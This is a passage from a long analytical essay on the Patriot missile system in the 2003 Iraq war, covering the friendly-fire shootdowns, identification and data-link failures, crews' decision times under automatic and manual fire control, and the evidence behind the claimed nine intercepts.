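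The critics can support different levels of automation for different situations. Experiments that Hawley and colleagues cite found that people and machines performed better together when they could shift tasks between them as conditions changed. Patriot already allowed a limited version of this, because a battery could require operator approval on ordinary days and switch to automatic mode when a large raid came. But the crew would still have to recognise the raid and switch in time after days or weeks of quiet, and Hawley says people are bad at that kind of sudden intervention.

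## The case that identification and communications were the main fault

An operator can only judge a shot on the information the battery has, and in 2003 many batteries had little on the friendly aircraft around them. Another explanation of the shootdowns is therefore that automatic engagement was a reasonable choice but relied on bad information. If so, the coalition could have kept automatic missile defence and lost fewer aircraft, perhaps none, by fixing its identification equipment and data links. The Defense Science Board gives this view some support, since it listed the failings in identification and data links ahead of automation and noted that both extended well beyond Patriot.

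### What the batteries were missing

Mode 4, the military's encrypted form of IFF, "performed very poorly" in Iraq, according to the Board. It had also done poorly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* gives one cause, from a briefing by the Army's lessons-learned centre. In earlier tests and exercises, so many stations queried the aircraft that the aircraft's transponders, which send the replies, became overloaded. Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing director, said joint tests had exposed communications problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s.

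Central Command blamed the Tornado shootdown on a failure of the aircraft's transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service. The British inquiry also found faults on the ground. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but it had no codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes would have helped only if some part of the Tornado's equipment was still replying.

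The same battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry thought that a wider view of the air traffic would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

Other batteries had similar trouble. The Board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone", because Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis ships had inadequate links and inadequate means of matching their tracks. Major Douglas's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an Army information paper that draws partly on the 32nd Command's own review, called long-distance communications a "major shortfall" in Patriot brigades. It said that units had worked out how to fit their defences together "on the fly". According to DefenseTech's *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms*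 (2004), soldiers had only unreliable mobile phones for checking a suspicious track with another battery.

Information about the faults was also poorly shared. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, reported that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but that nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion, watched its soldiers in Kuwait struggle with false tracks too. Once, a Raytheon employee burst in shouting at them not to shoot, and the soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Lieutenant White's father complained that the Army never warned the pilots.

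### How a false track can bring down a real aircraft

The radar was tracking a real object, the Tornado, so the interceptor flew to it. An interceptor fired at a false track should normally hit nothing.

A Patriot battery seems to have fired at a false track about 12 hours before the loss of the Tornado. A log quoted by DefenseTech records that the battery "auto engaged a spurious track" and that the missile launched before the crew could override it. That shot isn't among the eleven engagements in the usual count, all of which involved a real missile or aircraft. The Board's list of briefings includes one on "Patriot Volleys 2-15", which implies at least fifteen volleys, although several may have been fired at the same target. False tracks may therefore have drawn more fire than the official count shows.

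For the F/A-18, the accounts of Hawley, Ricks and Riggs can be combined into one sequence:

1. Interference produces false echoes in a radar. If they line up along a falling arc, the computer opens a track and classifies it as a ballistic missile.
2. The computer extends the arc backwards to a launch point and forwards to an impact point. Riggs's unnamed sources said that the screen at Echo Battery showed a launch from inside Iraq and an impact on Echo itself.
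3. A second battery and the battalion's command centre hold what appears to be the same track. The operators become more confident that the missile is real.
4. The command centre orders launchers to ready, and the battery, in automatic mode, fires.
5. The interceptor flies towards the missile's predicted position. Near that point a PAC-3 switches to its own seeker, which searches for the target, finds no missile and picks up the aircraft instead.
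6. The display shows the missile as destroyed. According to Riggs, the crews were euphoric, with no idea that they had hit a jet.

The first and fifth steps depend mainly on Hawley. Central Command's public summary, as Ricks reported it, described operators mistaking the jet itself for a missile but didn't explain how a jet could look like one.

### Postol's guess and Hawley's account

Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference but doesn't say whether it arose between radars or came from some other source. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol explained the physics behind his suggestion that Patriot radars had created false targets for one another. His explanation was an informed guess because he had not seen the classified inquiries and had to estimate where the batteries stood.

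A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. When two similar radars in the same operating mode track one aircraft, the first may receive its own echo and then, slightly later, an echo of the second radar's pulse from the same aircraft. If the first radar's computer treats the later echo as its own, it places a second object in the same direction but farther away. Postol calls this a ghost target.

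Postol gives the extra path as dL = c·dt + dR, where c is the speed of light, dt is the delay between the two pulses and dR is the difference between the distances they travel. A radar halves the round trip to get the range, so the ghost appears dL/2 beyond the aircraft. In his example, the delay is a tenth of a millisecond. Light covers 30 kilometres in that time, so, ignoring dR, the ghost appears 15 kilometres behind the aircraft.

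The ghost can also seem much faster than the aircraft. If a jet 7.5 kilometres away crosses the radar's line of sight at 0.85 times the speed of sound, a ghost 15 kilometres beyond it is three times as far from the radar and has to cover three times the distance to stay in line with the jet. The ghost therefore appears to move at about two and a half times the speed of sound, faster than any airliner or bomber and close to the speed of a short-range missile. Its apparent height is also three times the jet's, and falls as the jet flies away.

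This effect occurs only at certain aircraft heights and distances between radars. The delay also has to stay fairly steady, or the ghost would jump about instead of tracing an arc. Postol argued that under these conditions the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a missile such as the Al Samoud. The classification software would then be working correctly on false input. Tighter criteria like those the British inquiry wanted for anti-radiation missiles would do little against such a ghost.

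Postol and Hawley agree that interference could have put a ghost missile on the screen, but they differ on why an aircraft was there to be hit. Hawley thought that the F/A-18 was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time". In Postol's theory an aircraft is always nearby, because the ghost is an echo from it, and a battery firing at the ghost sends its interceptor roughly towards the aircraft. His slides don't explain how the interceptor then reaches the aircraft, and 15 kilometres is a long way for it to stray. Hawley's account of the seeker supplies that step, so the two explanations could both be right.

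One detail in Riggs's report supports a link between the aircraft and the false track. At Alpha Battery, about 100 miles south of Echo, the screen showed the other F/A-18 in White's pair change from an unknown object into a ballistic missile. Two jets appearing as missiles within a short time is hard to explain as coincidence. It would also fit Central Command's simpler account, that the system misclassified real aircraft. Riggs's sources are anonymous, and none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the public evidence is not enough to settle the question.

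Postol first suggested, in the Los Angeles Times soon after the shootdowns, that Patriot was misinterpreting IFF signals. His change of view shows how little the public evidence ruled out, though it doesn't count against the later theory. If that theory is right, commanders might have reduced the danger by spacing the radars out or varying their operating modes.

### Whether better information would have stopped the shots

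The Tornado shootdown is the best case for blaming identification and communications. Patriot was tracking a real aircraft, and a working IFF reply would have marked it as friendly. The crew had the authority to hold fire and, by the British inquiry's estimate, about a minute to decide, so they could have acted on better information.

The F/A-18 shootdown is a much harder case for this argument. If the missile was a false track, a perfect IFF system wouldn't have removed it from the screen, because a false track has no transponder and operators don't expect a ballistic missile to answer an IFF query. The display would have shown a friendly jet and an enemy missile near it. Riggs's sources said that the batteries' screens were showing friendly aircraft in the region at the time.

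Communications between the Patriot units made things worse that night. As Ricks reported from the summary, the second battery detected the supposed missile only seconds after the first, and each report made the other more convincing. But agreement between sensors is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of two radars shows a false missile in one case out of a hundred. Both will be wrong together in one case out of ten thousand if their errors are unrelated, but it could be close to one in a hundred if the same interference affects both. If Postol is right, the second radar may also have helped create the first battery's track.

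This objection doesn't defeat the Board's complaint, because the complaint was mainly about links between different kinds of system. A ship's radar or a satellite wouldn't necessarily share Patriot's errors. Space Command confirmed that the spurious track before the Tornado's loss was not a missile, but the interceptor had already been launched. Douglas noted, however, that Patriot would probably be the only system to detect short-range ballistic missiles. A crew that heard nothing from the Navy therefore couldn't conclude that there was no missile, and warnings from elsewhere often came too late to help.

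A crew can't use even the information on its own console without time to read it. An operator at Echo could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but according to Riggs, the interceptors were leaving before anyone could check. Alpha Battery was farther back and had a few more seconds. Its officers had orders to launch at the other F/A-18, but they waited to examine the flight data and didn't fire. If Riggs's sources are right, that delay saved the pilot's life.

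The next day's events fit the information argument even less well, because Echo battery made a better decision with less outside information than it had on the night it shot down White. Its screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, and it had lost contact with its command centre. The battery had the authority to shoot, but its officers held fire because they no longer trusted the system. Riggs's sources believed that the fifteen tracks were friendly aircraft.

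The battalion had known for weeks that its radars produced false missile tracks, and one of its officers had been writing daily reports about them, but these general warnings hadn't been enough. That weakens the objection that the officers had since learned something vital, that a convincing missile track could be a friendly jet. Distrusting the radar wasn't enough either, because a crew that ignores every track will also ignore a real missile. Better data would have let Echo's officers reject false tracks while still defending against real missiles.

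Engineers could write the software to hold fire automatically, without going through an operator, when another system reports a friendly aircraft close to the target. This version of the argument fits best with automatic engagement, and it would take the least time. It would need reliable links and tracks that matched across systems, which the coalition didn't have. Programmers would also have to decide how close a friendly aircraft must be to block a launch, because a real missile can fall through airspace full of friendly jets and too wide a limit could stop Patriot from firing at it.

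Most of these repairs could not have been made in March 2003. Coyle had written in 1995 that the services used different message formats and different methods of matching tracks, and these differences could not be fixed during a three-week advance on Baghdad. Commanders could more easily have required every battery to have its IFF codes and a working link to its battalion before it switched to automatic mode, and they could have told pilots about the false tracks. The Board recommended safe return corridors, routes on which air defenders expect friendly aircraft, but a corridor works only if crews check it and pilots keep to it. Government Executive reported that the Tornado came back into Kuwait outside its assigned zone.

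Supporters of automatic engagement can accept most of this argument, because it attributes the fault to the data and leaves the fast response to missiles intact. Critics of the automatic mode also get much of what they want, since on this argument a missile symbol on a Patriot display was poor grounds for firing. The Army's lessons-learned centre recommended both better communications and manual operation in its briefing. It also urged units to avoid "autonomous fire units", which here means batteries working without their battalion.

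The disagreement is over what to do with a battery whose communications links have failed. Critics of automation would take it out of automatic mode until the links were restored. Anyone who thinks the mode was sound and only the information was bad has good reason to agree, at least for targets other than ballistic missiles, because a battery has the worst information when it is cut off. The choice is harder for ballistic missiles, since that battery may be a camp's only defence against them.

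## How much time crews had to decide

Better information and more authority over the shot help a crew only if it has time to use them. Published figures for that time range from a few seconds to seven minutes, largely because they measure different things. Flight time runs from launch to impact. Warning time, for the troops under the missile, runs from the alarm to impact. The crew's decision time runs from when a track appears on the screen to the last moment an interceptor can be launched and still hit the missile far enough away to be useful.

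### From launch to impact

The 32nd Command's briefing gave flight times of six to seven minutes for the Al Hussein and three to four minutes for the Al Samoud and Ababil-100. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), the MIT slides that compared Patriot's two modes, used the same times for the Al Hussein and the Al Samoud.

Basic physics gives similar numbers. A missile launched at the angle that gives the greatest range stays up for about √(2R/g) seconds, where R is its range in metres and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula ignores air resistance and the short time under power, so it slightly underestimates the flight time. It gives six minutes for the Al Hussein, which had a range of about 650 km, and just under three minutes for a range of 150 km, the limit the United Nations set for Iraqi missiles after 1991. A FROG-7,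 with a range of about 70 km, would land after two minutes.

The Arms Control Association reported that the 32nd Command allowed 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7. That is most of the rocket's flight, and it includes the time before the radar detects the rocket. No Patriot engaged a FROG-7 in 2003, so the figure was not tested in combat.

A longer flight doesn't necessarily give the crew more time to decide. The Al Hussein fell so fast that it crossed the radar's field of view much more quickly than an Ababil-100 would, and in 1991 Patriot fired at it only in the last minute of its flight. The longer flight did give people outside the crew several minutes to see the launch and pass on a warning.

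### Why outside warning came late or not at all

American early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine. In 2003 an Army ground station processed the satellite data, identified the launch and released a warning over the military's data networks. Each step took time, and the delay mattered far more for short flights than for long ones. If the whole process took, for illustration, two and a half minutes, an Al Hussein would still have about four minutes to fly when the warning arrived, an Ababil-100 would have about one, and a FROG-7 would already have landed.

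The Third Infantry Division, which led the Army's advance on Baghdad, had this problem from the first day. When Iraq fired its first missiles at Kuwait City and at the 101st Airborne's assembly area, the division received no warning over either of its digital routes. One was Link 16, the data network the services share. The division's connection to it worked well and regularly showed more than 100 aircraft at once. But the missiles' flights were so short, and the ground station took so long to identify and release the information, that no missile warning came through.

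The other route ran over the Army's field communications network, which was never stable and couldn't deliver warnings to a headquarters on the move. Throughout the fighting, the division got missile warnings only by listening to an Air Force satellite radio channel. The division asked the Army to invest in faster processing.

According to the 32nd Command's briefing, Patriot batteries had much the same experience as the ground division, in that they first learned of a missile from their own radar. The division's experience alone wouldn't prove that the batteries were equally badly off, since they had different equipment. The Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* also criticises how little emphasis was put on connecting Patriot to the joint data network in Kuwait.

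A crew that received an early warning would have known that a real launch had taken place and where to look, and could have done some of its thinking before the track appeared. Otherwise, the crew had to do everything after the radar's first detection.

According to the briefing, troops had 30 to 45 seconds of warning in which to put on masks and reach a trench. That figure does not measure the crew's decision time. If the radar found the missile about a minute before impact, 15 to 30 seconds passed before the troops were warned. The crew could have been deciding during that delay, after the warning, or both.

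### A worked example

Postol estimated that a Patriot radar would detect one of these missiles at 40 to 50 km, about a minute before impact, and that the crew would then have tens of seconds to decide. His detection estimate is a reasonable starting point for an Ababil-100 aimed at something close to the battery:

1. **Detection.** The radar picks up the missile 45 km away and 60 seconds from impact. The missile therefore covers about 0.75 km per second on average.
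2. **Track confirmation.** The radar needs repeated looks before the computer can tell that the object is falling on a ballistic path. Allow 10 seconds, which is an assumption.
3. **Preparing the interceptor.** Herrera and Foltynova, in *How the Patriot Air Defense System Works*, give less than 9 seconds. Allow the full 9.
4. **The last useful intercept.** Put this at 15 km from the battery. The missile would need another 20 seconds to cover that distance, and the defence gives those seconds up.
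5. **The interceptor's flight.** At an assumed average of 1 km per second from a standing start, it takes 15 seconds to reach the same point.

The crew is left with 60 − 10 − 9 − 20 − 15 = 6 seconds.

The result depends heavily on how far out the last useful intercept lies.

| Last useful intercept | Latest launch, before impact | Left for the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km out | 23 seconds | 18 seconds |
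| 15 km out | 35 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 20 km out | 47 seconds | none; the launch is already 6 seconds late |

Fear of chemical warheads pushed the coalition towards the bottom of this table, where crews had less time to decide. A commander who accepted intercepts at 10 km would have given his crews three times as long as one who insisted on 15 km.

Detection distance matters just as much. Postol gives a range of 40 to 50 km. At 0.75 km per second, going from the middle of that range to either end changes the time available by nearly seven seconds, enough to eliminate the six-second window or double it. Herrera and Foltynova list the radar's range as 100 km. If the radar could detect an Ababil-100 at that distance, the crew would have well over a minute.

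The nominal detection range of 100 km is probably too generous for a small missile. A radar's range varies with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly the target reflects the beam, so an object with a sixteenth of an aircraft's cross-section is visible at only half the distance. A small missile seen nose-on could easily have a cross-section that small, so the nominal 100 km is compatible with Postol's figure of 50 km.

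The example also assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. If the computer prepares the interceptor while the operator studies the track, the crew gains up to 9 seconds. They would then have about 15 seconds to decide for an intercept at 15 km and 27 seconds for one at 10 km. Postol's "tens of seconds" is therefore plausible for the lower intercept but optimistic for the higher one.

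Bertuccelli's slides, which give a student's rough estimates, break the process down differently. He allowed 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 for the officer to verify the track and 20 to choose a launcher and load the data into the missile, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds before launch. If the process began one minute before an Ababil-100 hit, the interceptor would leave between 10 seconds before impact and 40 seconds after it. There would be enough time if the process began soon after the enemy's launch, and Bertuccelli did assume help from AWACS and other sensors, but in 2003 that help mostly didn't arrive in time.

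### The one engagement with a public timeline

The crew that claimed the first kill of the war gave the Los Angeles Times an account that allows a rough check on how long crews had to decide. When a green symbol appeared on the screens, Lieutenant Hackett at first took it for one of the simulated battles that crews ran for practice. The crew checked its speed and altitude and concluded that it was real. Specialist Bunch sounded the alarm. Twenty seconds later the system automatically launched two more Patriots, and the Iraqi missile was destroyed nine miles (about 14 km) north of the camp.

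The words "two more" imply that one interceptor had already been launched, but the article doesn't give the time of that first launch. The battery's commander, Captain Gregory Kentel, remarked that he had spent more than $3 million in ten seconds, at $1.3 million a missile. Taken literally, that puts all three launches within ten seconds, with the first about ten seconds after the alarm. But an offhand remark made almost two weeks after the event is weak evidence for such precise timings.

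Matise, writing for the Army's news service that day, and the 32nd Command's briefing both identified the target as an Ababil-100. They are better sources on the missile's type than the newspaper, which called it a FROG-7. If they are right, a crew facing an Ababil-100 had time to look at its speed and altitude before the first shot, or at least before the later ones. The intercept also came at almost the distance used in the worked example, so the crew may have had a little more time than the example's six seconds, perhaps because the radar found the missile further out or because some of the steps overlapped.

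However, the check didn't delay the launch, because the system was firing automatically and didn't need the crew to finish looking first. The account shows that a crew could read two numbers and sound an alarm in the time available, but not whether the same crew would have approved the shot soon enough if the launch had required its approval.

There is even less information about the other eight missiles. The U.S. Army published the results of the engagements but has not released the logs that would show when each track appeared and when each interceptor was launched. The distance at which the radar detected an Ababil-100 is not public either, and it would reduce the uncertainty in the worked example more than any other single number. Because some of the batteries' recorders were off, even the Army may lack exact times for some of the nine missiles.

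### How fast operators react

The published reaction times for Patriot are estimates and remarks rather than measurements. *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*, an undated Air Force article by Staff Sergeant Kelly White about a battalion in the Gulf, quotes First Lieutenant Justyne Foster, a tactical control officer, as saying that operators had "as little as 30 seconds" to decide whether to engage. That is a worst case from someone who did the job, and it is longer than any time in the worked example except under the most generous reading. But Foster was speaking of threats in general, and she described intelligence and the data link as vital to having that much time, while many batteries in 2003 had a poor link or none.

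Two sources give very different figures for how much time Patriot crews had during the Iranian missile attack on Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar in June 2025. In 256 Today's *Defending Iranian missile attack ‘largest single Patriot engagement in US military history’*, General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer, said that the defenders had "only seconds" to make complex decisions. UNDEF's *Misiles Patriot de EE.UU. para defender la base aérea de Al Udeid*, a page from Argentina's defence university, includes an estimate that crews would have about 120 seconds to succeed or fail. Both can be true if the two minutes cover the whole engagement and the seconds are for each decision within it. The Iranian missiles came from much further away than anything Iraq fired in 2003, so neither figure applies directly to the 2003 crews.

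Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, gives a lower figure. It claims that Patriot and the Navy's Aegis leave their human supervisors a window in the low single digits of seconds, but shows no measurement to support this. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the group proposes that US law require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, arguing that operators become a rubber stamp without a few seconds to process what they see. The proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, which would presumably include Patriot firing at ballistic missiles.

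A five-second decision would just fit into the worked example at 15 km. In that time, an operator already looking at the right part of the display could probably notice that a track labelled as a missile was flying at the speed of an aircraft, but could not call another unit and get an answer.

### Which kinds of control fit

In semi-automatic mode, where an operator approves every shot, 18 seconds is enough time to decide and 6 seconds is barely enough. A crew could decide in 6 seconds if it began checking as soon as the track appeared and had agreed beforehand on what would make it refuse to fire. A crew that was bored when the track appeared, or spent ten seconds wondering whether it was a drill, would decide too late. Hackett, for example, at first thought she was looking at a drill.

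With a veto, the battery still fires if the operator is too slow, but the operator may have almost no time to stop it, even when the incoming missile is far away. The decision window closes at the latest useful launch, but a battery in automatic mode can fire much earlier, as soon as the track qualifies and an interceptor is ready. This may have happened at Echo Battery on the night Lieutenant White died, when the interceptors launched before anyone could check the target's speed.

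Engineers could program the system to hold fire until close to the last useful moment, which would give the operator those seconds to decide. But when an interceptor malfunctioned at Hackett's battery, the system launched another to replace it. A battery that waited that long wouldn't have time to do that, so it would have to fire more interceptors at once or accept a greater risk of missing.

The crew can abort an interceptor in flight, which gives them some extra time to keep checking the track. In the worked example, the interceptor flies for 10 to 15 seconds. Launching at an uncertain track and aborting later wastes an expensive missile but doesn't delay the defence. This only works if the operator keeps doubting the track after launch, when everyone around him is waiting for a hit. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case could have aborted the interceptor but didn't.

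After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put launchers on standby. Hawley believes they did this to get a "second look" before the system fired. For that to work against an Ababil-100, somebody at battalion had to see the track, decide, and pass the order to the batteries, and a launcher had to come off standby, all before the deadline. No public figure exists for how long this took. Even a fast crew would have spent part of the available time relaying an order instead of examining the track.

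Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles does not reduce the time available to engage an Ababil-100, because the system still fires at it without waiting. The limit delays fire at other targets, such as the Tornado that was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile, for which the time available was different.

Eighteen seconds is too short to get approval from higher command. The crew has to send the request by radio, and someone has to understand it and reply. A slow voice exchange could use up the full 18 seconds before anyone had assessed the track. A senior commander could give permission in advance, for example by clearing a battery to fire at any ballistic missile during a particular night, but he would then be deciding how far to trust the system hours before anyone had seen the track.

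## What the Iraqi missiles threatened and what Patriot stopped

Iraq began firing missiles on 20 March, the first day of the invasion, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, none of them Scuds, over the next thirteen days. According to the 32nd Command's briefing, the missiles mainly threatened camps, which held between 4,000 and 12,000 people each.

| Date | Missile and launch area | Heading for | Patriot's response |
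|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Ababil-100, from near Basra | Camp Thunder, a US desert camp in Kuwait | A US battery fired three interceptors; one hit |
| 20 March | Ballistic missile, from near Basra | US forces in Kuwait | An interceptor launched from Ali Al Salem reportedly hit |
| 21 March | Ballistic missile | Not stated | Kuwaiti batteries engaged it alone |
| Four others: three by 24 March, one more by 27 March | Ballistic missiles | Not stated | Officials reported all four destroyed |
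| 27 March | Al Samoud, from just north of Basra | Ground forces headquarters at Camp Doha, Kuwait | A battery fired two interceptors; one hit |
| 1 April | Ballistic missile, probably from the southern edge of Baghdad | A desert camp near Najaf, Iraq | A Patriot interceptor destroyed it |

Most details of the first two engagements come from the crew's account and from the Los Angeles Times' *Revamped Patriot System Downs 2 Missiles Aimed at U.S. Forces*. The crew took the first missile for a FROG-7, but the briefing identified it as an Ababil-100. The row of four is based on running totals that officials gave during the war. A coalition spokesperson counted six missiles destroyed by 24 March, as Boese reported, and Central Command counted eight by 27 March, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Claims PAC-3 Success Against Iraqi Missiles*. The missile of 1 April brings the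 total to nine. These totals deserve some caution because the coalition spokesperson also said on 24 March that every interceptor fired so far had been a PAC-3, but the PAC-3 accounted for only two of the nine missiles.

Kuwaiti batteries took part in three of the engagements, according to the briefing. If they alone carried out the one on 21 March, US units engaged eight ballistic missiles, and Hawley's count of eleven engagements by US units should be ten. The share of US engagements that brought down a friendly aircraft would then rise from 18 to 20 percent. One of the nine successes would also not be evidence for the American way of operating Patriot, unless the Kuwaitis operated theirs the same way.

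Iraq also gave the defenders time to get ready. The battery at Camp Thunder had been in place for only four days when it fired. Until two days before the invasion, Patriot radars regularly broke down in the harsh conditions, and Raytheon had to send engineers into the field to fix them. The Arms Control Association noted that if Iraq had attacked the crowded camps a week earlier, US forces might not have had a working defence.

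### The fourteen missiles that Patriot did not engage

Patriot fired at fewer than half of the missiles Iraq launched. The 32nd Command recorded 23 launches during the three-week advance on Baghdad:

| Weapon | Launched | Engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles, chiefly Ababil-100 and Al Samoud | 14 | 9 |
| FROG-7 rockets | 4 | 0 |
| Cruise missiles | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 9 |

Other counts are lower. In April 2003 Central Command reported 15 ballistic missiles, nine destroyed and six not engaged, and one cruise missile. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), drawing on coalition aircraft mission reports, counts 19 surface-to-surface missile launches. The 32nd Command had months to gather reports from other units, so its higher figure is probably the best, though even that is a minimum.

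According to the command's history, four of the fourteen missiles that Patriot did not engage were out of range of any battery, and one blew up shortly after launch. The history gives no explicit reason for the other nine, but implies that at least three were on courses that threatened nobody.

Patriot is designed to leave such a missile alone. An unpowered missile follows a predictable arc, so the computer can extend the track to the ground and compare the impact point with the area the battery has to defend. If the missile is going to land in empty desert, firing at it wastes an interceptor and puts another fast object into airspace full of friendly aircraft. In April, Central Command's spokeswoman told Boese that all six missiles on her list were "not fired at, based on the predicted impact area". Her six may overlap with the command's later categories, since a missile beyond the reach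 of every battery also lands somewhere undefended.

Patriot did not fire at any of the four FROG-7s, which had the shortest flights of any ballistic weapon Iraq launched. Nine of the 18 ballistic missiles and rockets went unengaged. If those nine had been random, the chance of all four FROG-7s being among them would be about 4 percent, so something about the FROG-7 probably mattered. It may have been the lack of time, but the rocket's range of about 70 km is at least as good an explanation. From most of Iraq it couldn't reach the camps in Kuwait, and troops on the road to Baghdad had thinner Patriot cover. In either case, Patriot had no success in 2003 against the kind of target for which the argument from speed is strongest.

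A cruise missile flies low and level, under power the whole way, and can turn. Radars have trouble following one near the ground, and it can look like an aircraft to an operator. Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, described two of the five cruise missiles in a report that Military.com summarised in *Patriots* (2003). Both were Seersuckers, old Chinese-made anti-ship missiles. One came down outside Camp Commando in Kuwait on the morning of 20 March, and the other reached the Kuwait City waterfront on 29 March. According to Samson, the second landed just offshore from a shopping mall, but *Doha military personnel remain vigilant despite SCUD alerts*, an article about troops at Camp Doha, reported that it hit the mall.

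The 32nd Command played down these attacks because they killed nobody, but it also wrote that more of them "may have forced us to change our tactics". Batteries told to watch for low, aircraft-like targets would have had far more friendly jets to mistake for missiles, so Patriot's failure to stop the cruise missiles may well have spared some pilots.

### The evidence for nine kills

Officials used the word "success" loosely at first. Government Executive reported that, in the months after the war, Army officers said Patriot had successfully engaged nine missiles, meaning it had shot at nine and none had done any damage. That standard is easy to meet, because an inaccurate missile will often miss a camp by itself, and the engagement counts as a success even if two interceptors also miss it.

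The Army had good reason to want firmer evidence of intercepts than it had shortly after the 1991 war, when it claimed to have intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it engaged. The General Accounting Office later found that the strongest evidence supported about 9 percent of the claimed intercepts, or roughly four missiles, and Israel thought Patriot might have hit only one. Brigadier General John Urias, of the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, said the Army had learned from this and fitted its Patriots with data recorders.

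Some of those recorders were off in 2003, so Lieutenant General Cosumano's claim of nine out of nine relied partly on other sensors. He said that "in almost all cases" scientific data showed the intercept, and that one could almost see the Iraqi missiles break up. Such evidence was stronger than it would have been in 1991, when Scuds broke up by themselves and fragments therefore did not prove an intercept. If an Ababil-100 or an Al Samoud broke up just as an interceptor arrived, the interceptor was almost certainly the cause.

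The Defense Science Board was slightly more cautious than the Army. It "conservatively" declared eight of the engagements successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and it judged the ninth a probable success. This fits Cosumano's "almost all". He and the Board may have qualified their claims because of the same engagement, though neither identified it.

The Board was not entirely independent of the Army. Its government adviser, Mike Eison, came from the Army office that managed the missile programmes, and he briefed it on Patriot's performance against the Iraqi missiles and the data available for judging it. But the Board also heard from others, including Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US Navy. It criticised Patriot severely over the friendly-fire cases, so it seems unlikely that it deliberately favoured Patriot when judging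 the intercepts.

Outsiders still can't check the result. An Army official said in autumn 2003 that the assessment would come out in "weeks rather than days". The U.S. Army made the formal announcement in December 2004, repeating the score without releasing the radar data behind it. The Board's full report is classified. The public statements also refer to destroyed missiles without specifying how many times the interceptor destroyed the warhead, which could have mattered a great deal if any warhead had been chemical.

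A little physical evidence supports the first kill. The Los Angeles Times reported that the missile aimed at Camp Thunder was later found to have carried no chemical or biological agent. Presumably someone recovered and tested the wreckage, which would at least show that the missile did not land on the camp.

Patriot destroyed every missile it engaged, but not every interceptor hit a target. At Camp Thunder, one of the three interceptors malfunctioned and destroyed itself in mid-air, and its replacement exploded harmlessly over the desert. The two PAC-3 kills took four PAC-3 interceptors. Central Command never announced how many interceptors the batteries fired in total, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate per shot.

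Firing in pairs can make a mediocre interceptor look very good over a handful of targets. Matise noted on the first day that some Pentagon officials reportedly had doubts about using the PAC-3 because they weren't sure it had been tested thoroughly. Its 2002 trials gave them some grounds. Of seven PAC-3s that were due to fly, two destroyed their targets, one hit its target without destroying it, one missed, and three failed to launch. If each PAC-3 in Iraq had only that two-in-seven chance of destroying its target, and the two shots at each target were independent, a pair would succeed 49 percent of the time (1 − (5/7)² = 0.49), and two pairs would both succeed 24 percent of the time. The missile's chances in Iraq were probably much better, because the targets were slower and simpler than the ones in the tests, but two kills out of two are too few to establish that.

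If Patriot destroyed all nine missiles, a 95 percent confidence interval for its underlying success rate runs from about 66 to 100 percent. If the interception the Board rated only probable was a miss, the interval starts at about 52 percent. The evidence rules out a repeat of Patriot's 1991 performance, but it doesn't justify planning on every missile being stopped.

### Samson's objection

Samson accepted the nine intercepts but criticised the way the Army presented them. In Military.com's *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality*, she called the claim of a perfect record "at best, a wild twisting of the facts". She took the 23 launches in the Army's own history and subtracted the nine intercepts, the four missiles out of range and the one that blew itself up. That left nine missiles "which should have been intercepted and were not".

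Her subtraction is right, but the word "should" needs more support than she gave it. Much depends on which missiles make up the nine. If the five launches with an official explanation were all ballistic missiles or rockets, then her nine consist of the five cruise missiles and four others. Take away the three that apparently threatened nobody, and a single ballistic missile is left without an excuse. On that assumption, the score changes as follows:

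| What counts as a failure | Score | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| An engaged missile that survived, by the Army's count | 9 of 9 | 100 |
| The same, treating the Board's probable case as a miss | 8 of 9 | 89 |
| Any launch within range that didn't blow itself up (Samson) | 9 of 18 | 50 |
| Samson's count without the cruise missiles | 9 of 13 | 69 |
| The same, without the three harmless trajectories | 9 of 10 | 90 |

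Samson's 50 percent figure is too harsh as a measure of missile defence, because it counts a correct decision not to fire as a failure. It is fairer as a measure of how well Kuwait and the coalition were protected from Iraqi missiles of every kind. The missile that landed outside the fence at Camp Commando was a danger to the soldiers there whether or not it was ballistic.

She was also right that the official score depends on a definition. The Defense Science Board wrote that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened "areas designated for Patriot defense". A missile that hits soldiers outside those areas therefore doesn't count as a failure. This definition also explains how the Board could write that none of the attacking missiles caused any loss of life, although one that Patriot never engaged killed people at an American brigade headquarters near Baghdad on 7 April.

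Samson also pointed out that Patriot never faced the Scud, which it had failed against in 1991, and that the missiles it did face were slower and easier to hit. The Board partly agreed, since it had remarked that the targets were slow and didn't break up. The nine kills are therefore better evidence of how Patriot performs against the Ababil-100 and the Al Samoud than against ballistic missiles in general.

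### What a leaker would probably have done

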